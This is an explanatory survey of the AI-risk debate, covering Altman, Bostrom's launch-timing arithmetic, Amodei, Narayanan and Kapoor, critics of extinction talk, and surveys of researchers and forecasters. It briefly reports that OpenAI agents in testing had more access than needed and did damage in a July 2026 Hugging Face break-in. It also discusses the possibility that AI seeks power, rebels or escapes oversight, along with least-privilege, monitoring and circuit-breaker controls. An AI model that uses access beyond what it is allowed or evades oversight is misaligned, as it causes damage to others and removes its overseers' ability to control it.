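Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks the transformation is already under way. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. The singularity is an old name for the point when machine progress far outpaces human abilities. Fortune (2026) traces the term's popularity to Kurzweil, who predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people would more or less merge with computers around 2045.

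Altman expects several feedback loops to speed up AI progress. AI helps researchers build better AI, revenue from AI pays for more data centers, and eventually robots will build more robots. He thought 2026 would probably bring systems that could reach new insights, and 2027 might bring robots that could work in the real world. By the 2030s, he wrote, intelligence and energy would be "wildly abundant", though people would still love their families and swim in lakes. Unlike Andreessen, he expects "whole classes of jobs going away", but he thinks the world will be rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before.

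Altman suggests first solving the alignment problem, then making superintelligence cheap and available to everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to solve alignment, and Altman doesn't explain how he would.

### What a year's delay costs

If AI will cure diseases, delaying it will let people die who could have been saved. Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called such preventable deaths "a form of murder". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works through the argument in detail and puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year.

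Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of the roughly 62 million deaths that occur each year. Getting it a year sooner would save 31 million people, while extinction would kill about 8 billion. Hurrying by a year therefore saves lives on average only if it raises the probability of extinction by less than 0.39 percentage points, which is 31 million divided by 8 billion. By this calculation, someone who thinks another year of safety research would cut the risk from 10 percent to 9 percent should want to wait, while someone who thinks it would cut the risk only to 9.9 percent should want to hurry.

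| Assumption | Added risk at which a year's hurry stops saving lives |
|---|---|
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.08% |
| AI prevents half of deaths | 0.39% |
| AI prevents all deaths | 0.78% |
| AI prevents half of deaths, and extinction also costs 800 billion future lives | 0.004% |

Whether delaying AI is worthwhile depends far more on whether future people count than on how good the medicine is. But the hardest input to estimate is how much safer a year's delay would make AI. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent doesn't help, because it is an estimate of the total risk, not of how much another year of work would reduce it.

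Bostrom's best-known result is that launching superintelligence now could raise life expectancy even if the probability that it kills everyone were just under 97 percent. The limit is this high partly because he compares launching now with never having superintelligence. He counts only people who are already alive and assumes that without superintelligence they would live 40 more years on average. If AI kept their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more. Launching then raises their life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the probability that AI kills everyone. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

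Few people propose never building superintelligence, however. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want it eventually. He also models the choice of launch date, where waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer but people go on dying in the meantime. Launching immediately is usually best if the risk is low, while a higher risk usually justifies waiting, though for less than ten years. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very quickly and pointless if it improves very slowly. Caring less about the distant future favors a longer wait, unless life after AI would be much better than life now. In many of the scenarios he models, Bostrom recommends developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully. Andreessen, by contrast, regards any slowdown as a form of murder.

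In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. But a patient decides only for themselves, while whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone, including 90-year-olds and 9-year-olds, who might sensibly make different choices. In the version he posted online, Bostrom cautions that the paper leaves out other important considerations, including the view that reducing existential risk comes first.

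The case for developing AI quickly depends much more on medicine than on wealth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which AI makes people richer but may kill them. If the value of an extra dollar falls quickly enough as people get richer, a planner acting in everyone's interest should accept very little risk of extinction, however fast the economy grows. Extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way.

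Delaying superintelligence also has dangers. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a superintelligence could protect humanity from other threats, such as engineered diseases. Delay therefore tends to reduce total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all the other risks combined.

The calculation assumes that the cures require superintelligence. Amodei's own example of AI succeeding in biology is AlphaFold, a specialized system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. If tools like that can produce many of the cures, governments could delay superintelligence with far fewer lives lost.

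### The forecasts against the results of 2026

Altman's prediction of new insights came true in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software that checks proofs line by line, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

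AI's abilities are often difficult to measure, but a proof checker can verify whether a proof is correct. These results therefore show that AI can make major discoveries in mathematics. They don't show that biology will speed up as much, because mathematics doesn't require animal experiments, clinical trials or regulatory approval, and so avoids most of the limits on Amodei's list.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. This is strong evidence that AI already improves one part of health care, but the trial did not show that the women lived longer. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent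 less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers had to wait for those cancers to appear before they could count them, which is the kind of delay Amodei warned about.

AI has improved hurricane forecasts, which is surprising because the atmosphere is chaotic. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's model predicts storms three days ahead as well, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that through 6 September the model's forecasts of storms' paths beat the US National Hurricane Center's official ones by up to 30 percent at five days. Forecasters were evidently not yet close to the limits of what anyone can predict. But an extra day's warning saves people only if they leave, and this improvement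 doesn't show how many more days AI can add.

Academic achievement comes first on Andreessen's list of things that intelligence improves, but the evidence on AI tutors is mixed. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that eight weeks of teacher-led work with the company's tutor raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee and found that Khan Academy's lessons produced small gains, about the same with an AI tutor as without one. Students seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) found that access to a tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

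None of this proves that AI can't teach, and the Sierra Leone result is impressive, though it comes from the company that makes the tutor. But an AI that can answer a question correctly doesn't necessarily help a student learn the answer, and a more capable one might not either if students ignore it or let it do their homework.

Productivity growth across the economy looks ordinary so far. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. At that rate, output per hour would double in about 33 years. Andreessen wrote that if machines replaced all human labor, productivity growth would be "absolutely stratospheric", and nothing like that has happened. AI can solve famous mathematical problems,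 but the average worker produces only slightly more than before. A later surge is still possible, since companies take years to reorganize around a new technology and the most striking mathematical results are only months old.

### One premise, two forecasts

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a darker companion to his first essay. He repeats his definition of powerful AI and says it could be one or two years away, partly because AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and so helps build its successors. He also asks what a national security adviser would fear from the country of geniuses. It might have aims of its own, help terrorists kill millions, or let a dictator or a company seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it might put huge numbers of people out of work or change the world too fast for anyone to cope. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s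 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

Amodei is critical of prophecies of either salvation or doom, but he thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully. He rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AI seek power, and says people who believe it mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof. In Anthropic's research, models pick up many humanlike motives from their training text and do not pursue one goal single-mindedly. But he thinks some of those motives could be dangerous, and that a model might learn to rebel from science fiction about rebellious machines.

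Amodei thinks AI could cure most diseases and fears it could destroy humanity, both because he expects machines to soon be much more capable than people. Andreessen also expects an "intelligence takeoff" but denies that it is dangerous. Because Amodei holds both views, he is hard to classify. AFP lists him with the doomers, while the mathematician Haggstrom, who fears extinction, accuses him and Bostrom of arguing for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent. Amodei does say that stopping AI is "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would continue developing it, and he wants democracies to slow down only as far as their lead allows.

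Because the two forecasts share this premise, evidence of rapid progress doesn't favor either one. A machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is more likely to design a cancer drug, and also more likely to outwit the people overseeing it. An optimist who answers Yudkowsky by citing the latest breakthrough also supports Yudkowsky's case. Slow productivity growth and disappointing results from AI tutors are some evidence against both salvation and doom within a few years.

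## Positions outside the two extremes

Yudkowsky and Amodei disagree about humanity's chances, but both expect machines far more capable than people. Others doubt that such machines are coming, or think the prospect matters less than what companies and governments already do with AI. This group is not a moderate centre, since some of its members hold views as strong as Yudkowsky's, and they disagree with one another nearly as much as he and Amodei do.

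### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they class it with electricity and the internet, which changed most of life, but over decades and while people stayed in control.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages that people usually lump together as "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society, which may require new habits, laws and ways of running a company. In Narayanan's slides of the same title, the language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and someone who uses the editor to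 make a simple app is an early adopter. Invention can move quickly while daily life changes slowly, because each later stage has its own limits on speed.

Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and then changed how they trained and hired people.

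Early figures on AI fit this pattern. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The same study estimated a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people were about 25 percent more productive in the hours they used AI. The benefit was therefore large for users but small for the economy. O'Reilly quotes a similar point, based on figures from Sam Altman, that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 percent of its paying users used its reasoning models on a given day. All these figures predate the agents of 2026.

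Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records that predicted sepsis well, since doctors give antibiotics to patients they think have sepsis. But a warning is most useful before a doctor suspects sepsis, when there is no such prescription yet.

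Errors like this are hard to spot in a complicated model, which gives careful institutions a good reason to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars took more than two decades because letting them learn by trial and error on the road would have caused crashes.

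In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes six claims from *AI as Normal Technology*, starting with the claim that AI will spread slowly. A hospital may take years to approve a system while its doctors consult a chatbot on their phones. More importantly, an AI company that uses AI for its own research doesn't have to persuade a hospital or a regulator. The sepsis case is good evidence that cautious buyers adopt AI slowly, but the people who worry most about rapid progress are thinking of AI companies that already own the technology and aren't cautious about using it.

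### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea. They argue that because people use tools, the fair comparison is between AI and people who have AI. In chess, a human partner adds almost nothing to the AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real tasks to resemble chess. They predict, for example, that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Mathematics, like chess, may already be an exception.

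Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but say that people would lose control only if a system also gained power and then used it against them. Yudkowsky and Soares see little hope of keeping such a system from gaining power, so they think the outcome depends on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power. They borrow the computer-security rule of "least privilege", which gives a program only the access it needs for its job, and add monitoring, audits and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set limit.

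They doubt the value of training a model to refuse harmful requests. A model can't distinguish a shop's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, because the difference lies in how the email is used. They would put the main defences in email filters, browsers and staff training, which are needed against human fraudsters anyway.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 supports some of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's argument, since OpenAI's agents evidently had more access than they needed. It fits less well with the essay's claim that a reckless system would fail early tests and go back for redesign long before anyone trusted it with something important, because these agents did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them.

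Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, in the unusual sense that research might show the true risk is zero. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is a different kind of risk, because no measurement taken today can settle whether there will be one in the next decade. This classification is reasonable, but astronomers responded to the 2 percent by watching the asteroid more closely, and nobody yet has an equivalent way to observe an AI's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research. They disagree with the AI Futures Project about what to do before the results come in.

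They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on models that anyone can download. Knowledge of how to build such AI is already widespread and training costs are falling, so they think enforcement would have to become draconian. They also argue that nonproliferation would leave the world dependent on a few companies' models, so a flaw in one would affect users everywhere, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

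They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks. Many of their proposals would help in almost any future, including early-warning systems, reporting of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers and better tools for people defending computer networks. Others would not, such as open models and more competition, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. For this reason they expect compromise between the two worldviews to fail. Concentrating AI in a few companies might contain a superintelligence, but it might also give those companies enormous power over everyone else. A half-measure could easily give them some of that power without containing a superintelligence.

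### What Narayanan said in 2026

On 9 July 2026, four months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Narayanan gave a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. AI was by then advancing very quickly in software engineering and in AI research itself, and audience members were worried about their jobs. The published version, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), maintained that the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Narayanan took that possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it, because he thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He did expect future jobs to be radically different.

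Narayanan also said that someone who thinks AI will replace everything people do within a few years might sensibly make as much money as possible now. He thinks AI will amplify what people can do, so he advises people to build skills and warns that those who choose the money could waste the best time in history to learn.

Narayanan and Kapoor's framework is meant to hold until evidence contradicts it, so it needs a test that could show when that has happened. Ordinary productivity growth in 2026 is a weak test, because they would predict it and so would many people who expect superintelligence in the 2030s. A better test is the speed of adoption in consequential work, which the original essay names as a key thing to track. If hospitals and courts handed decisions to new systems within months, that would be strong evidence against the framework.

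*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes a different step in the reasoning. It argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, at least at first, they can still do serious harm, and AI may still differ in kind from earlier technologies. It nevertheless accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because an abnormal technology makes strong defences even more necessary.

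### Common ground with "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows, also came out in April 2025. Its writers include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. At a two-day workshop that July, members of both teams looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. This led them to write a joint statement with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft. Asterisk magazine published it on 12 November.

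*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points on which the two teams agree. They define "strong artificial general intelligence" (strong AGI) as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that nothing will be normal if it arrives within a decade.

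They disagree about whether it will. Narayanan and Kapoor think no company can build such a system in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from slow experience in the world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. None of the three had a median of 2027 when they published *AI 2027*.

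Both teams think AI might soon match experts on most existing tests and still fail at simple errands. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't book a flight to London by mistake. Both teams agree that alignment is unsolved, that AI must not control critical systems, that outsiders should audit the most advanced models, and that governments should watch for companies secretly using AI to improve AI very rapidly.

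A forecast can be wrong even when opponents agree on it. Both teams expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Barely a year after they published this, Claude had helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis. People could dispute whether Claude worked independently, since Alpöge was involved, and some wouldn't count mathematics as science, but both teams seem to have been too cautious.

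To write the statement, the two teams looked for beliefs they already shared about the next few years. Neither compromised on its long-term forecasts, which differ greatly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had explained in one section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* is hard to find.

### The harm AI already does

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna are much more dismissive of the whole debate. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, they argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a jumble of software and that chatbots produce plausible text without understanding it. In their view, people who predict doom and people who predict salvation both exaggerate what the products can do. Meanwhile, they argue, companies use the products to cut jobs, watch people and make unfair decisions about them.

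The mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 is strong evidence against the claim that they are mostly hype, because a proof that software has checked line by line is more than plausible text. But the argument that these systems cause harm doesn't depend on that claim, since a program that wrongly rejects a tenant does the same damage however capable its model is.

Lennard (2026) objected to the choice between "AI apocalypse and AI redemption" in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept, 14 September). She thinks this framing distracts people from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Philip Ball goes further in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calling extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, share the suspicion about executives'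 motives but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. They are right to separate the motives from the danger, because a self-interested warning can be true.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, makes a more philosophical case. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how others reason about them. They complain that people treat superintelligence as inevitable, and so ask how to align it rather than whether anyone should build it. They also object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. On this view, if extinction would prevent 800 billion future lives, cutting the risk by one in a million counts as saving 800,000 people, which outweighs the good done by any hospital or civil-rights law. They reply that a person's dignity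 isn't a quantity that a large enough number can outweigh, and that the probabilities are only opinions.

This is a good argument against anyone who relies on tiny probabilities and vast future populations. It doesn't apply to Hinton, who thinks there may be a 10 percent chance of disaster within the lifetimes of people now alive. Ten percent of 8 billion people is 800 million, without counting future generations.

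AlgorithmWatch's own work is more practical. Its researchers tested chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation and found that they didn't effectively protect regional candidates in Germany and Switzerland. It also develops methods for assessing, before anyone relies on an AI system, how it would affect people's basic rights.

Narayanan and Kapoor share many of these concerns. They write that if AI is normal, then bias, inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophe. A review of their essay in the online law journal Jotwell adds that their argument against drastic restrictions doesn't extend to laws on deepfakes or lost jobs. But their essay leaves out military AI, which is half of Lennard's complaint. Some critics of AI also dislike the word "normal". Watters (2026) rejected it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on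 AI in education.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said in 2022 that stories about superintelligence might distract from more pressing issues. In a 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper, answers the editorial with the risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That principle is a reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't settle whether the discussion distracts from other problems.

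Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether stories about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in the United Kingdom. One group saw five news items about existential risk, another saw five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten the items from real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

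Headlines about existential risk slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller increase could have been due to chance. Participants in the third experiment thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

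One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). They found no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Overall, the evidence is fairly good that a few alarming headlines don't make readers care less about bias or job losses.

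*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post by a writer worried about extinction, concluded from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because participants could rate every danger highly on a questionnaire, while newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. Lennard and AlgorithmWatch worry mainly about attention from the press and lawmakers. The experiments didn't measure that, or the effect of years of such headlines. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

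AlgorithmWatch reports that the funder Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, and that a fellow it sponsored worked for one of the four senators who led the US Senate's policy work on AI. This shows that people worried about extinction have had money and access. It doesn't show that they have distracted from present harms, because the money and the senators' time might not have gone to those harms otherwise.

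### LeCun's doubts

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta before leaving to start his own company, rejects the extinction argument for different reasons. He expects machines to surpass people eventually and looks forward to it, but he doesn't think large language models will do so, because they learn from text and he thinks a system needs a model of how the physical world behaves before it can plan well. In 2024 he still said the best systems were less intelligent than a house cat.

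He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He argues that humans compete for status because they evolved as a social species, while orangutans are intelligent but mostly solitary and have no wish to dominate others. In his view, engineers would give a machine its objectives and build in limits. He compares this to making jet engines safe, which engineers did over decades by improving real engines and could not have done before those engines existed.

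The results of 2026 have weakened his case against language models, at least in mathematics and programming, though a proof is little evidence of whether a system understands a kitchen. His point about domination is true of orangutans but doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that a machine would seize resources because they are useful for some other goal. His best argument is the comparison with jet engines, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that superintelligence would allow a second try.

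### Three camps, two sides

Among people who fear extinction, people who expect vast benefits and people who focus on present harm, any two groups can ally against the third, depending on the question.

| Claim | Fear extinction | Expect vast benefit | Focus on present harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments should regulate AI much more strictly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Extinction gets too much attention | No | Yes | Yes |
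| AI may match people at most work within a few years | Yes | Yes | No |

Each pair in these alliances sincerely agrees on the point in question, usually for different reasons, but disagrees on the next. The table simplifies individuals' views. LeCun expects great benefits but would reject the last claim if it referred to today's language models. Bengio fears both extinction and the concentration of power. Narayanan and Kapoor want firm rules for how people use AI but oppose most limits on who may build it, so they don't fit any column.

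A two-sided debate has to put two of the camps on the same side. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark argued that it does. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't, but for different reasons. LeCun described a powerful and beneficial technology whose problems engineers would solve. Mitchell doubted that AI would be capable enough to threaten humanity any time soon, and was more worried about disinformation and lost jobs. A listener persuaded by Mitchell would have voted the same way as one persuaded by LeCun, though the first had reason to want stricter rules for AI in elections and workplaces and the second had reason to want researchers left alone.

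## What researchers, forecasters and the public believe

The Munk Debates ask an audience to vote for or against a motion, so the vote can't show how many people hold a view in between, but surveys can. If most people hold intermediate views that the public seldom hears, something is filtering those views out. The public division partly reflects real disagreement if well-informed people are also far apart.

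### What AI researchers answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest published survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023. The survey was sent to people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 of them, about 15 percent, replied. Grace works at AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that had run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022.

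Each respondent to the extinction questions saw one of three versions. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the deadline.

| Cause and deadline | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points |
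| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 19.9 points |
| Human inability to control future AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points |

The third row is a reason not to quote these figures to a decimal place. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the researchers who were asked about losing control gave a median twice as high. The samples are large enough that chance is a poor explanation for the difference in means. More likely, the mention of losing control brought a specific scenario to mind, and a specific scenario feels more probable than an unspecified one.

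A fourth question produced a lower mean. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Extremely bad outcomes, "such as human extinction", got a median of 5 percent and a mean of 9 percent. By this measure researchers had become less worried since 2022, when the mean was 14 percent, but the mean on the first question in the table had risen from 15.7 to 16.2 percent.

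Few of these researchers share either of the two public forecasts. About 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Only one researcher in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 25 percent or more. When asked what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, 80 percent chose the current speed or one somewhat faster or slower.

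The respondents were also doubtful that AI systems would seek power, which is an important step in Carlsmith's calculation. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have in 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one with a median rating below an even chance.

### How one survey supports opposite headlines

A newspaper could correctly report the median in the first row of the table under the headline "Typical AI researcher gives humanity a 95 percent chance", while another could correctly report the mean under the headline "AI researchers put risk of catastrophe at one in six".

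Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 76 percent. The median, the midpoint of the ranked answers, is 5 percent. The mean is 16 percent, and the two highest answers account for nearly three-quarters of it. If the highest answer rose from 76 to 96 percent, the mean would rise to 18 percent and the median would stay at 5 percent.

The median better describes what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is more useful to someone who has to make a decision and doesn't know which of the ten to believe, because treating each as equally likely to be right gives 16 percent. Neither figure alone shows that some researchers think the danger is close to nil while others think catastrophe is more likely than not. A third headline, "Half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent risk", is roughly right for the version of the question about losing control (51 percent) but less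 accurate for the version with the lowest share (41 percent).

Fifteen percent is a normal response rate for a survey of this size, but people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues also found that researchers who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey, found that the experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. People who fear extinction like this result because it suggests that the arguments persuade those who study them, but it may equally be that people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety than those who find the idea silly.

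Researchers who know how to build AI may also be poor at predicting its progress. Taken together, these same respondents gave AI an even chance of solving something like a Millennium Prize problem within 27 years. Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, within three years.

That result makes a newer survey desirable. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and AI Impacts promised the results "soon" in its October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark. A journalist who writes in December 2026 that "AI researchers believe" some figure is therefore very likely quoting what they believed in 2023, before they had seen an AI agent carry out a break-in.

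Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median estimate was 10 percent, and nine in ten estimates were between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk because the models learned from much of the same text, so their estimates are far from independent.

### The people the public hears from

The best-known people in the debate disagree with each other more than the researchers in the survey do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates for eleven prominent people, from below 0.01 percent for LeCun to 99.9 percent for Yampolskiy. Their median is about 20 percent, four times the researchers' figure. Five of them are clearly above 25 percent, a level that only one in ten researchers reached when asked about extremely bad outcomes. The comparison is rough because the list mixes extinction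 with lesser catastrophes and comes from second-hand collections, but it is still the best sign in these data that public argument overstates the division. People become known for their p(doom) partly because it is unusual, and television programmes rarely invite researchers to give an estimate of 5 percent.

Audiences at events about AI risk are also self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event, where the organizers asked attendees a version of the 2023 question before the talks began. The mean answer was 50.5 percent. AI had advanced a lot since 2023 and the wording was slightly different, but the main reason for the gap is most likely that people who attend an event about extinction are already worried about it. Their answers are therefore a poor guide to informed opinion in general.

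### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a tournament in which 169 participants, unlike survey respondents, had to argue about their forecasts. Eighty were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on questions about the near future, such as elections and wars. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease or existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, and they were rewarded for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

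The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12 percent and about 2 percent. Longterm Wiki's summary of the tournament includes the experts' 20 percent estimate for a catastrophe from any cause, which readers can easily mistake for a figure about AI.

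Individual forecasts differed far more than the medians did. Excluding seven people who answered zero, forecasts of extinction caused by AI ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 percent at the 95th. The participants were still far from agreement after months of discussion.

Some of this may come from how people handle small numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. Their estimates were much lower if they first saw the odds of some rare events. Superforecasters have had plenty of practice with rare events, but someone without that practice may say 5 percent to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

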